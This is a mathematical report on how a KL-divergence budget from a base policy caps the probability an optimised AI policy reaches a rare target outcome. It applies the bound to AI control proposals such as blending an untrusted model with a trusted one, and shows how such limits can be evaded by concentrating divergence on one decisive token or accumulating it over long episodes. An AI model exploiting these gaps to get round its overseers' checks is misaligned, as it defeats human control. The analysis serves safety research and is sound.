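# How KL divergence from a base policy limits the probability that an optimised policy reaches a target outcome

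## What KL divergence measures and what it has to do with optimisation

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in statistics in 1951, and it later became standard in information theory and machine learning. People who train AI systems start with a system whose behaviour they know fairly well, change it to score higher on some objective, and use the KL divergence to keep it close to the original. They do this partly for safety, because a system can score well in ways nobody wanted, and one that stays close to a familiar starting point has less room to do so.

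This intuition can be made mathematically precise. A small divergence limits how much the changed system can raise the probability of any given outcome, whatever its objective. The proof uses only a few ideas, and one small example can illustrate most of them.

### Policies, outcomes and likelihood ratios

A policy gives the probability of each action, or each output, in each situation. Suppose an online shop uses a program that answers complaints by imitating the shop's human clerks. For a certain kind of complaint, it chooses among four replies. The program's initial policy is the base policy, the reference for measuring later changes. The shop then trains the program to earn better ratings from customers. Because customers like getting their money back, the program learns to offer full refunds half the time. Its policy after this training is the optimised policy.

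A target outcome is any set of end states whose probability we want to know. It can be desirable or undesirable, and in much of the safety literature it is something people fear. In this example, the target outcome is that the shop pays money back, which two of the four replies lead to.

| Reply | Money paid back? | Base policy | Optimised policy | Likelihood ratio | Log₂ of the ratio | Contribution in bits |
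|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise | no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Ask for details | no | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/2 | −1 | −3/16 |
| Offer a partial refund | yes | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer a full refund | yes | 1/16 | 1/2 | 8 | 3 | 3/2 |

The target outcome has probability q under the base policy and p under the optimised policy. Adding the two refund rows gives q = 1/8 and p = 9/16. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable something is under the optimised policy than under the base policy. It is 8 for a full refund and p/q = 4.5 for the target outcome as a whole.

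### The divergence and its direction

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, where the average runs over what the optimised policy does. With π(a) for the optimised policy's probability of action a, and π₀(a) for the base policy's, the formula is

KL(optimised‖base) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

with the sum taken over all actions. The last column of the table holds the terms of this sum, and they add up to 17/16, or about 1.06. The unit is the bit because the logarithms are to base 2. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, which suit the algebra better; one nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same divergence is about 0.74 nats. Single terms can be negative, as two of them are here, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Other names for the quantity are in circulation, among them "informational divergence", which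 appears in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information*.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a helpful way to read the number. Imagine an observer who does not know which of the two policies is at work. A full refund favours the optimised policy by eight to one, which is three bits of evidence, and an apology is one bit of evidence the other way. If the optimised policy is in fact the one replying, the observer gains on average 1.06 bits of evidence for the truth from each reply. (Cohen and colleagues treat long sequences of actions and take the worst case over everything the agent might observe. For a single reply their measure comes down to this one.)

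Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence. KL(base‖optimised) averages over what the base policy does, and for the shop it is 11/16 of a bit, or about 0.48 nats. "The KL divergence between two policies" is therefore ambiguous, and the usual labels "forward" and "reverse" don't resolve the ambiguity. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) calls the divergence "forward" when the fixed target is on the left and the model being trained is on the right, which makes KL(optimised‖base) the reverse divergence. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) calls the same expression forward. Only the written order of the arguments reliably shows which divergence is meant. In this report, "KL divergence" without further qualification means KL(optimised‖base).

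The order matters because the two directions are sensitive to opposite kinds of change. Suppose an optimised policy performs one rare action half the time and halves the probability of everything else. If the base policy performs that action once in a million occasions, KL(optimised‖base) is about 6.2 nats. If the base policy performs it once in a trillion, KL(optimised‖base) is about 13.1 nats. The reverse divergence is about 0.69 nats in both cases, because it averages over the base policy's behaviour, where the rare action hardly ever occurs, and so reflects almost only the halved probabilities of the other actions. If the base policy never performs the action, KL(optimised‖base) is infinite, so any finite limit on it rules the action out.

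The reverse order, with the reference first, is the right test for omissions. *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making* (2026) grades learned driving policies against a reference planner, and chooses this order so that a learned policy scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to a joint manoeuvre the planner rates as critical. Someone worried that a system will do something its predecessor almost never did needs the other order, KL(optimised‖base), which Cohen and colleagues accordingly describe as the "safety-conscious" way to keep two policies close. They point out that more familiar distances, based on the plain difference between probabilities, can stay small even when the optimised policy takes up an action that is almost absent from the base.

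Cohen and colleagues add that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy will remain very unlikely, but this depends on how much divergence one allows. KL divergence averages the log likelihood ratio over the optimised policy's actions, so an action with a very large ratio can add little if the policy rarely takes it. Suppose the base policy takes an action with probability one in a trillion, and the optimised policy takes it with probability one in a hundred but otherwise keeps the base policy's proportions. The likelihood ratio for that action is ten billion, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.22 nats.

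### Optimisation as making the improbable probable

Optimisers bring about results that would hardly ever happen without them, and this old observation connects KL divergence to optimisation. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) quantified it using an agent's ranking of possible outcomes and a measure of the size of each portion of the outcome space. The outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved occupy some share of the whole space. The agent's optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share.

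An agent that achieves the second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes has hit a target covering a quarter of the space, which counts as two bits of optimisation. Setting a switch that would otherwise be equally likely to be on or off counts as one bit, however important the consequences. The measure uses a logarithm because the improbabilities become enormous. Yudkowsky gives the example of shuffling a book's letters at random, which would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

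Counting outcomes works only if they deserve equal weight, which they usually do not. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, therefore replaces the count with a default probability distribution over what would happen if the agent did nothing or acted in some standard way. Two bits of optimisation then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four.

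KL divergence can equal Yudkowsky's measure when the base policy is used as the default. Suppose that an optimiser makes the target outcome certain, so that p = 1. It diverges least from the base policy if it drops every action that misses the target and scales up the rest in proportion. In the shop, this means offering partial and full refunds half the time each. The probability of each reply rises from 1/16 to 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 8 every time the program acts, and the average of its logarithm is three bits, or 2.08 nats. In general, the scaling factor is 1/q and the divergence is log(1/q). This is exactly Yudkowsky's measure if the target is "everything at least as good as what the agent achieved".

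The scaled-up base policy makes the target certain with the smallest possible divergence. Any policy that always hits the target has a divergence of log(1/q) plus its own divergence from the scaled-up base policy, and the second term cannot be negative. If the program gave everyone a full refund, for instance, the likelihood ratio would be 16 and the divergence would be four bits. Three of those bits come from making a payout certain, and the fourth comes from restricting which payout is given. Making an outcome certain takes a divergence of at least about 6.9 nats if its base probability is one in a thousand, and about 13.8 nats if it is one in a million.

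A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to its use of the probability of doing "at least this well" without an optimiser. The reader wanted to compare the probability of the actual event without an optimiser with its probability given one. If every optimiser in question is known to exert at least a hundred bits, then a ten-bit result is evidence that none was present, however surprising it looks by itself. This comparison is a likelihood ratio, and KL divergence is the average of its logarithm.

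Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin should not come up heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around the sun to power its efforts to make sure the coin is gone. By Yudkowsky's measure, this is at most one bit of optimisation, because the coin already had an even chance of not showing heads. His measure depends only on the outcome the agent cares about. A KL divergence taken over the agent's actions would be much larger, because a base policy of ordinary coin-tossing gives almost no probability to engineering on that scale.

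Other commenters pointed out that bits do not measure effort. Printing ten million alternating digits takes only a few lines of code, yet it scores slightly higher than producing a ten-million-digit file that plays as a pleasant song. This is a weakness in a measure of intelligence, but it is closer to an advantage for limiting what a system can bring about, because the limit holds whether the system reached its result by intelligence, brute force or luck.

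The choice of default is harder to dismiss. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is more or less the entire problem, because someone has to decide how likely an outcome was to begin with. The commenter's example was that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert. KL limits avoid this difficulty by defining the default as whatever the base policy does, which one can observe by running it. The results then depend heavily on which base policy one picks.

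### Why people want a bound of this kind

A bound based on KL divergence is attractive because it requires only the KL budget D, which is the largest divergence allowed, in nats, and q, the base policy's probability of the outcome. Yudkowsky's measure requires the agent's preferences, whereas this bound can be calculated without knowing the optimiser's goal, methods or intelligence. The same inequality applies to every outcome, including those that nobody thought to forbid.

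*how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* reproduces a story that shows why limiting divergence is useful. Someone in a wheelchair owns an Outcome Pump, a device that works by "pouring probability into some outcomes, draining it from others", and asks it to get their mother out of a burning building. The gas main explodes and hurls her out. This meets the request, and adding more conditions might only have led to some other horror. Limiting the device's divergence from the ordinary course of rescues would help even if the owner had never thought of gas mains. Hardly any rescue happens by explosion, so making one likely would use up a lot of the allowed divergence.

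*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a 2024 proposal, applies the idea to a pair of AI models. Operators run a powerful model of unknown safety alongside a weaker one they consider harmless, and blend the two models' output probabilities so that the result stays within a set divergence of the weaker model. According to the proposal, this puts "a mathematical ceiling on the impact" of the combination. The proposal also gives a reason to limit divergence rather than the length of the powerful model's answers. A doctor who asks which of two drugs to give needs one bit of information, but a natural reply takes a dozen words. A length limit would have to allow for all of those words, whereas the divergence counts only what the powerful model changes in an answer that the weaker model could largely have written.

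One reply to that proposal is that the KL penalty for making an unlikely action certain grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely it was. If the harmless model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, an optimised policy can make the stabbing certain with a KL divergence of about 27.6 nats, the natural logarithm of a trillion. We therefore need evidence on how tightly KL divergence limits the probability of such outcomes at the budgets people would really use, and on whether stricter methods do better, such as quantilisers, which cap the likelihood ratio itself.

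The argument also assumes that the base policy can be trusted, which still has to be established. The ceiling is computed from q, the base policy's probability of reaching the target outcome, so it is only as accurate as q. For the outcomes that matter most, q is too small to measure by observation. In the systems Cohen and colleagues have in mind, the base policy is also a learned imitation of people, and it may give some probability to things those people would never do.

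Leaving the base policy unchanged keeps the divergence at zero but improves nothing. Developers optimise a system so that it does things the base policy seldom does. Those improvements require divergence, and allowing more divergence also raises the ceiling on the probability of outcomes the developers fear. Theorems about that ceiling can't settle whether a system can be worth building while its divergence stays small enough to protect anyone. That question requires experiments and evidence from actual training.

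## The theorem: how far a KL budget can raise the probability of an outcome

Suppose the base policy reaches a target outcome with probability q, and an optimised policy has a KL divergence from the base policy of at most D nats. Then the optimised policy's probability p of reaching the same outcome has an upper bound that depends only on q and D. The proof first reduces each policy to its probability of reaching the target, then solves the resulting inequality for p.

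### Reducing two policies to one yes-or-no question

The first step uses the data processing inequality, the theorem that passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase the divergence between them. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, describe it as folklore and explain that transforming the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. In the complaints program, someone who learns only whether the shop paid money back cannot gain more evidence, on average, about which policy is at work than someone who reads every reply, because the person reading the replies also knows whether the shop paid.

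Now sort every possible result into two groups, "target" and "not target". After the sorting, each policy amounts to a biased coin, which lands on "target" with probability q for the base policy and p for the optimised one. The KL divergence between two such coins is

d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ),

and since sorting cannot increase the divergence, d(p‖q) ≤ D.

In the shop, where q = 1/8 and p = 9/16, d(p‖q) comes to 0.54 nats, while the full divergence between the two policies is 0.74 nats. An exact identity accounts for the difference:

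KL(optimised‖base) = d(p‖q) + p · (KL within the target group) + (1 − p) · (KL within the other group).

Training greatly increased the share of refunds that were full, and this change within the target group contributes the missing 0.19 nats. The other group contributes nothing, because training halved the probability of both its replies and so left their proportions unchanged. A KL divergence is never negative, so the identity also proves the inequality for this kind of sorting.

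The target can be a set of replies or a later event in the world, provided that a given action has the same consequences whichever policy chose it. Both policies' actions then pass through the same process, so a KL budget measured on their outputs also limits how much the probability of the event can rise, even if it happens much later. This condition can fail, for example, if customers hear that the shop has a generous new program and start inventing complaints. Customers then behave differently under the two policies, and a divergence computed from the policies' replies misses part of the change.

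The same inequality holds for harm that comes in degrees. Let q and p be the averages under each policy of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a day's takings that the shop refunds. To prove that d(p‖q) ≤ D, Gerchinovitz and colleagues draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and count a "hit" whenever it falls below the score. The probability of a hit equals the average score, so the inequality for yes-or-no outcomes applies.

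### Solving for the largest probability

The divergence d(p‖q) is zero when p = q and increases as p rises above q, reaching ln(1/q) when p = 1. If the budget is less than ln(1/q), the ceiling is the one value of p above q at which d(p‖q) equals the budget. A budget of ln(1/q) or more imposes no ceiling, because the optimised policy can make the outcome certain.

No simple formula gives p, but trial and error finds it quickly. Suppose the outcome has a base probability of one in a million and the budget is 1 nat. Reaching the outcome half the time would require 6.21 nats, far over the budget. Reaching it 10% of the time would require 1.06 nats, slightly over, and 9% would require 0.94. Narrowing the gap gives a maximum probability of about 9.5%.

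With D = 0.01 the ceiling is about 0.16%, and with D = 10 it is about 76%. Making the outcome certain requires 13.8 nats. At 0.01 nats per reply, an observer would need about seventy replies, on average, to gather one bit of evidence that the policy had changed, yet the outcome can become more than 1,500 times as likely. This likelihood ratio adds little to the divergence because the optimised policy still rarely reaches the outcome.

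Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the inequality also holds for averages. If D is the average divergence over a collection of situations, it limits the average probability of the target over the same collection. The same limit need not hold in each situation. Suppose a developer measures an average divergence of 0.01 nats over a thousand prompts. The policy could match the base policy on 999 of them and diverge from it by 10 nats on the last. If the target had a base probability of one in a million on every prompt, its probability on the last one could be 76%. The average over all the prompts would still be below 0.08%, within the ceiling of 0.16%.

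### Three approximations and where each one works

For rare outcomes, the most useful approximation comes from rewriting the divergence as

d(p‖q) = p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln( 1/(1 − q) ) − h(p),

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. This entropy never exceeds ln 2, its value for a fair coin. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it is safe, and rearranging gives

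p ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

For a one-in-a-million outcome and a budget of 1 nat, the formula gives 12%, while the true maximum is 9.5%. At 10 nats it is within about a percentage point of the true maximum. The formula is less accurate for small budgets because the ln 2 term does not shrink with D. For a one-in-a-million outcome, it never drops below 5%, even at D = 0, when the optimised policy is the base policy. It is also uninformative when q = 1/2, because it then gives a limit of at least 100%. Gerchinovitz and colleagues point out that replacing ln 2 with ln(2 − q) makes the formula informative even there.

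Dropping the ln 2 gives D/ln(1/q), which is always below the true ceiling and so cannot serve as a guarantee. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) proves that the true ceiling approaches this value as q shrinks and D stays fixed. The paper studies how much worse a classifier can perform when its data shift within a divergence budget, which leads to the same mathematical problem. For the one-in-a-million outcome, D/ln(1/q) gives 7.2% at 1 nat, and at 0.01 nats it gives 0.07%, less than half the correct figure.

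The second approximation is for budgets much smaller than q. Close to p = q, the graph of d(p‖q) is nearly a parabola, (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), and setting this equal to D gives

p − q ≈ √( 2q(1 − q)D ).

In the shop, a budget of 0.001 nats can raise the chance of a payout from 12.5% to about 14%, and the approximation is accurate to within 0.05 percentage points. For an outcome with a base probability of one in a million, the approximation is accurate only if the budget D is well below a millionth of a nat. At 0.01 nats, the formula gives 0.014%, about one-eleventh of the true maximum. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the same formula gives the exact maximum, until it reaches 100%, when the budget limits half the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence.

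Pinsker's inequality, the best known of the three, is p ≤ q + √(D/2). It is the square-root formula with q(1 − q) replaced by its maximum, 1/4, and unlike that formula it is a true upper bound for every q and D. It works well for outcomes that happen about half the time, but it is very loose for rare ones because it allows them the same increase as an outcome with probability 1/2. For an outcome with a base probability of one in a million, it allows 71% at 1 nat and 100% from 2 nats upwards. Ordentlich and Weinberger sharpened the inequality in 2005, and the version that Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive from their result replaces D/2 with D/ln(1/q) once ln(1/q) exceeds 2.

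The table compares the guaranteed bounds for an outcome with q equal to one in a million.

| Budget D (nats) | True ceiling | (D + ln 2)/ln(1/q) | Sharpened Pinsker | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 12% | 27% | 71% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 60% | no limit |
| 10 | 76% | 77% | 85% | no limit |

At small budgets all the formulas are loose enough to mislead, and a few lines of code will solve for p exactly, so there is little reason to rely on the formulas for a real decision. They are more useful for seeing how the ceiling depends on the KL budget D and the base probability. With D fixed at 1 nat, the ceiling is 22% for an outcome with a base probability of one in a thousand, 9.5% for one in a million, 5.9% for one in a billion and 4.3% for one in a trillion. Making the outcome a billion times rarer lowers the ceiling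 only about fivefold.

### Why a better proof cannot lower the ceiling

The bound is tight because some policy reaches it. That policy multiplies the base policy's probability for every action in the target group by p/q, and for every other action by (1 − p)/(1 − q). This moves probability to the target and keeps the proportions within each group. The two "within" terms in the identity given earlier therefore vanish, and the policy's divergence is exactly d(p‖q). Some of the trained complaints program's divergence came from changing the ratio of partial to full refunds. With the same 0.74 nats, a program that kept the two equally common could pay out 64% of the time instead of 56%.

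Aigner-Horev and colleagues argue in the opposite direction. They start from any distribution within the budget and replace each likelihood ratio with the average ratio in its group. The probability of the target doesn't change, and the divergence cannot rise, because averaging never increases the mean of a convex function. So a policy with only two likelihood ratios, one for each group, can always match the highest achievable probability of reaching the target. The same argument works for many other divergences, though they give different ceilings. For example, a fixed χ² budget limits the probability of very rare outcomes much more tightly than a fixed KL budget, which Aigner-Horev and colleagues say will "permit a much stronger amplification of rare events". *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) addresses the same weakness in statistics, treating KL-type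 bounds as suited to typical quantities and using a different divergence for rare events.

The construction assumes that a policy can pick out the target group directly, as it can when the target is a set of its own outputs. If the outcome also depends on chance, the same KL budget may raise its probability by less. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* describes a gambler with two levers, one of which succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The base policy pulls each equally often and so succeeds half the time. Always pulling the better lever gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy. For an outcome with q = 1/2, that budget is enough to allow certainty, but the gambler's success rate rises only to 50.5%. No policy can do better, because a policy can choose the lever but cannot control whether it succeeds.

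The ceiling still holds for the gambler, but it is far too high. Someone who knows how little the actions affect the outcome can prove a much lower limit, but this requires an extra assumption that does not follow from q and D. That assumption would also be hard to justify for a system whose outputs people read and act on. In text generation, the target is often a property of the text itself. In that case, chance plays no part once the words are chosen, and the ceiling is exact.

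### The least that a given probability must cost

The same inequality implies that reaching the target with probability p requires a divergence of at least d(p‖q) nats. If the outcome has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, raising that chance to 1% requires at least 0.08 nats, 10% requires 1.06, 50% requires 6.2 and 90% requires 12.1. The divergence needed per additional percentage point is smallest at the start, which is unfortunate for safety because even a 1% chance of most of the outcomes people worry about would be intolerable.

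A developer can use this bound to set the budget. To keep a one-in-a-million outcome from becoming more than ten times as likely, D must not exceed d(p‖q) with p equal to ten in a million, which is about 0.000014 nats. For any rare outcome, the budget that permits a tenfold increase is about 14 times q. A KL limit can therefore keep a rare outcome rare only if the budget is roughly as small as the outcome's base probability. Such a budget leaves almost no room for improving anything else, since even an outcome that happens half the time could gain only about a quarter of a percentage point.

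The inequality also gives a lower bound on q. If an optimised policy reaches an outcome with probability p at divergence D, the base policy must reach it with probability at least exp(−(D + ln 2)/p). Gerchinovitz and colleagues use the inequality in this way to prove lower bounds on the probabilities of rare events. Suppose an optimised model does something alarming on half its runs of a task, at a divergence of 5 nats. The base model must then do the same thing with a probability of at least about 1 in 90,000 per run, even if no tester ever saw it. The bound therefore gives some information about base rates too small to measure directly, but only after optimisation has made the behaviour visible.

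### Bostock's limit on impact

Bostock applied the theorem to AI safety in *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, which proposes blending a powerful model of unknown safety with a weaker, trusted one. The post uses three variables: the past, the AI's output, and the future. The AI's policy determines how the output depends on the past. The future depends on both the past and the output, and this dependence is the same whichever AI is used.

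Bostock's lemma is that if a blended policy stays within a fixed divergence budget of the trusted model for every possible past, then the resulting distribution of futures stays within the same budget of the one the trusted model would have produced. The past is the same in both cases, so the divergence over past and output together is an average of the divergences for each past, and it cannot exceed the budget. Bostock then treats past and output as a single variable. The future depends on this variable in the same way under either AI, so by the data processing inequality, the divergence between the two distributions of futures cannot exceed the budget either.

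The lemma requires the budget to hold for every history, not only on average, so a policy cannot concentrate its divergence on one prompt in a thousand. The base model must also sample with some randomness, because a finite budget rules out every output that the base model never gives.

Bostock then applies the lemma to the probability that the combined system takes over, calls the resulting bound "very weak", and concludes that developers cannot count on security measures that work against a weaker model to work against a stronger one. The ceiling grows in proportion to the budget, while a safer base model lowers it only through the logarithm of 1/q. Reducing the budget therefore lowers the ceiling far more than making the base model safer does. With a budget of 1 nat and a base model that causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million, the ceiling is 9.5%. Cutting the budget to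 0.1 nats lowers it to 1.2%, while cutting the base model's probability to one in a billion lowers it only to 5.9%.

Reducing the budget also offers a fairly favourable trade-off, because it lowers the ceiling on rare outcomes by a larger proportion than it reduces the possible gain on common ones. If the base policy reaches an ordinary, desirable outcome half the time, a budget of 0.1 nats can raise that probability to 72%, and 0.01 nats can raise it to 57%. The smaller budget therefore gives up about two thirds of the possible gain, but it lowers the ceiling on the one-in-a-million outcome by nearly seven eighths. This is because gains on common outcomes shrink with the square root of the budget, while the ceiling on rare ones shrinks almost in proportion to it.

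The commenter who objected that a one-in-a-trillion stabbing requires a KL divergence of only the logarithm of a trillion identified the same weakness, and if anything understated it. The 27.6 nats in that example are enough to make the stabbing certain, but a stabbing need not be certain to be unacceptable. Bostock's doctor, choosing between two drugs, needs one bit of information from the powerful model. If the operators allow exactly that, 0.69 nats, and the model uses it on the stabbing instead of the drug, the probability of the stabbing can reach 3%, thirty billion times its base rate. A budget just large enough for one useful binary choice is therefore too large to guarantee safety against an act the base model would almost never perform.

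The commenter suggested a different rule, under which the unknown model may choose only among the most likely actions that together make up 98% of the trusted model's probability. This rule can still allow a deadly action, although the commenter reasoned that it could not if the trusted model never gives such an action more than a 1% chance. If the trusted model spreads its probability evenly over 100 actions, the rule allows 98 of them, which may well include the deadly one, and the unknown model could then choose it every time. Excluding deadly actions entirely would be a great improvement on a KL budget, because the divergence needed to make an action certain grows only logarithmically as the action becomes less likely under the trusted model. Barring every action with a probability of 1% or less would exclude them, but it would also bar almost every complete answer of any length, since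 any particular sequence of a few dozen words is very improbable.

### A rare cure and a rare catastrophe

The bound is the same for any two outcomes that are equally likely under the base policy, whether they are good or bad. Suppose a research assistant's base policy produces a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, and instructions for a catastrophe equally rarely. Developers who want the cure half the time must allow a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats, and that budget would also permit a policy that produces the catastrophe instructions half the time.

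It would not permit both. The ceiling applies to any set of outcomes, so we can treat the cure and the catastrophe as a single target with a base probability of two in a million. At 6.2 nats, their combined probability cannot exceed about 53%. Divergence used to raise the probability of one outcome is largely unavailable for raising the other. If the assistant produces the cure on half of its attempts with the minimum divergence this requires, all other outcomes keep the same relative probabilities as under the base policy, and the catastrophe is about half as likely as it was under that policy.

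Actual budgets are unlikely to fit so exactly. Suppose the developers allow 7 nats and the assistant uses 6.2 of them to reach the cure half the time. The remaining 0.8 nats are enough to give the catastrophe a probability of about 7%, or instead to make the assistant's answers shorter or more polite. In each case the measured divergence is 7 nats, so the developers cannot tell from that number alone which change they have made.

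## Proofs for long action sequences and distant effects

The upper bound on p applies to a long conversation or a month of an agent's work as well as to a single reply, provided that D is the divergence over the whole sequence. Developers usually measure divergence one step at a time, so they need a rule for adding up the divergences from each step.

### Adding up an episode

Consider an episode in which a policy acts, observes what happens, and acts again. Let sₜ be everything the policy has seen when it makes its t-th choice, and aₜ the action it picks. The world then produces the next situation with some probability w(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ). Under the optimised policy, the probability of the whole episode is the product

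w(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · w(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · …

and under the base policy it is the same product with π₀ in place of π. Dividing one by the other gives the episode's likelihood ratio. Every w appears in both products and cancels, which leaves only the ratios π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ). The logarithm turns their product into a sum, and averaging over the episodes that the optimised policy produces gives the chain rule:

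KL(whole episode) = expected value of Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ) ).

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the rule in this form, and *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derived it earlier for systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Because the w terms cancel, a developer can calculate the divergence without modelling the world. Whether the other party is a customer or a stock market, the developer needs only the two policies' probabilities for each action.

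The expected value is taken over the situations that the optimised policy reaches, so estimating the divergence requires transcripts from that policy. Suppose an agent's base policy opens the company's payment system in one episode out of ten thousand, while the optimised policy opens it in half of its episodes and behaves quite differently once inside. A developer who compares the two policies on transcripts from the base policy will hardly ever see the payment system, and will report a divergence far below the true one.

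### What 0.01 nats per token adds up to

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A divergence of 0.01 nats on a single token can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most 0.16%. At the same divergence per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens, or about three pages, has a total divergence of 20 nats, which is more than the 13.8 nats needed to make that outcome certain.

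| Tokens at 0.01 nats each | Total D (nats) | Ceiling on p when q is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 5 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 76% |
| 2,000 | 20 | no limit |

Twenty nats would be enough to make an outcome certain even if its base probability were one in 485 million. To keep a 2,000-token answer within 1 nat, the developer would have to limit the average to 0.0005 nats per token. To keep the one-in-a-million outcome from becoming more than ten times as likely, the limit would have to be about seven billionths of a nat per token. Episode length therefore matters as much as the per-token figure, which is why Cohen and colleagues tested longer episodes.

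Divergences of independent runs add up too. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same rule for the independent components of a single action. If a developer runs an agent a thousand times at 0.01 nats per run, the total divergence is 10 nats. An act with a base probability of one in a billion per run has a base probability of about one in a million of happening at least once in those thousand runs, and 10 nats of divergence can raise that to at most 76%. Independent runs that each stay within 0.01 nats can reach 55% but not 76%. A popular system may produce a million replies in a day, which at 0.01 nats per reply comes to 10,000 nats. At that scale, a small divergence per reply does not guarantee that a rare event will remain unlikely to happen at least once.

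### Uneven spending and limits on each step

A limit on total KL divergence, or on the average per token, lets the optimised policy concentrate its divergence on a few tokens, just as a limit on the average over prompts lets it concentrate on a few prompts. Suppose one of an agent's 2,000 tokens determines whether it deletes a database, and the base policy chooses deletion once in a million times. An optimised policy can copy the base policy on the other 1,999 tokens and always choose deletion at that one. Its total divergence is 13.8 nats, an average of 0.007 per token, which would satisfy a per-token limit of 0.01.

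Optimisation tends to concentrate divergence in a few choices whenever those choices decide the score, because divergence elsewhere uses up the KL budget without raising the score. Suppose the policy writes the whole text itself, and let v be the base policy's chance of reaching the target from a given point in the text. The policy that makes the target certain with the least KL divergence multiplies each token's base probability by v after the token divided by v before it. Tokens that leave v unchanged keep their base probability. Along any text that reaches the target, these ratios multiply to 1/q, where q is the base policy's chance of reaching the target from the start. If the target is a dangerous sentence that the base policy starts once in 100,000 texts and completes one time in ten, starting the sentence takes 11.5 nats, completing it takes 2.3, and the rest of the text takes none.

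A developer can instead limit the KL divergence at every step in every situation, for example to 0.01 nats per token. How much this helps depends on how the outcome comes about.

For the database, it helps a great deal. A single token determines whether the database is deleted, so the probability of deletion can rise to at most 0.16%, however long the episode is.

Now suppose the agent could do the damage at any of the 2,000 tokens, with a base probability of one in two billion at each. The base probability for the whole episode is again one in a million. Within the per-token limit, the optimised policy can raise the probability to about 0.076% at every token, which gives a 78% chance of damage over the episode.

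The problem is even worse when small changes accumulate over many actions. Suppose a text contains 2,000 choices between a friendly and a hostile wording, and the base policy makes each one independently with equal probability. It will choose the hostile wording at least 1,107 times in about one text in a million. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per choice, the optimised policy can choose the hostile wording 57% of the time and reach that count in about 94% of texts, although no single choice looks unusual.

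A per-step limit also blocks useful changes that depend on one token, such as always giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question that the base policy gets right half the time. It is a sensible precaution when the concern is a single identifiable command, but it works poorly when harm can build up from many ordinary choices.

### Effects at a distance

Most outputs matter because of what they cause later. For example, an email might change a manager's mind, the manager might then change an order, and the order might change what a factory makes. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, proved that the KL divergence can only stay the same or shrink along such a chain. He measures it in bits and treats it as the amount of optimisation that has reached each step.

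M₀ denotes the policy's outputs, and M₁, M₂ and so on denote the successive links. Each link depends only on the one before it, and in the same way whichever policy produced the outputs. The proof splits the joint divergence of two neighbouring links in two ways.

The joint divergence of M₀ and M₁ equals the divergence of M₀ plus the divergence of M₁ given M₀. The second term is zero because the manager reacts to a given email in the same way whoever wrote it. The joint divergence also equals the divergence of M₁ plus the divergence of M₀ given M₁, and this last term cannot be negative. The divergence of M₁ is therefore at most that of M₀. Repeating the argument for each later link shows that the divergence at every link is at most that of M₀.

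This proves the data processing inequality. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, in a more general derivation, that the gap between the two sides of the inequality is exactly the average conditional divergence that the proof drops. In the example, this gap is the evidence about the policy that someone could still find in the email after learning the manager's decision.

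Wentworth illustrates his measure with a marble that could be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. The possibilities have halved twice, so this is two bits of optimisation. To see how optimisation is lost over a distance, suppose someone else later picks up the box and, half the time, shakes it flat so that the marble could again be in any slot. The marble is now in one of the four lower slots with probability 62.5%, and the divergence has fallen from 2 bits to 0.45.

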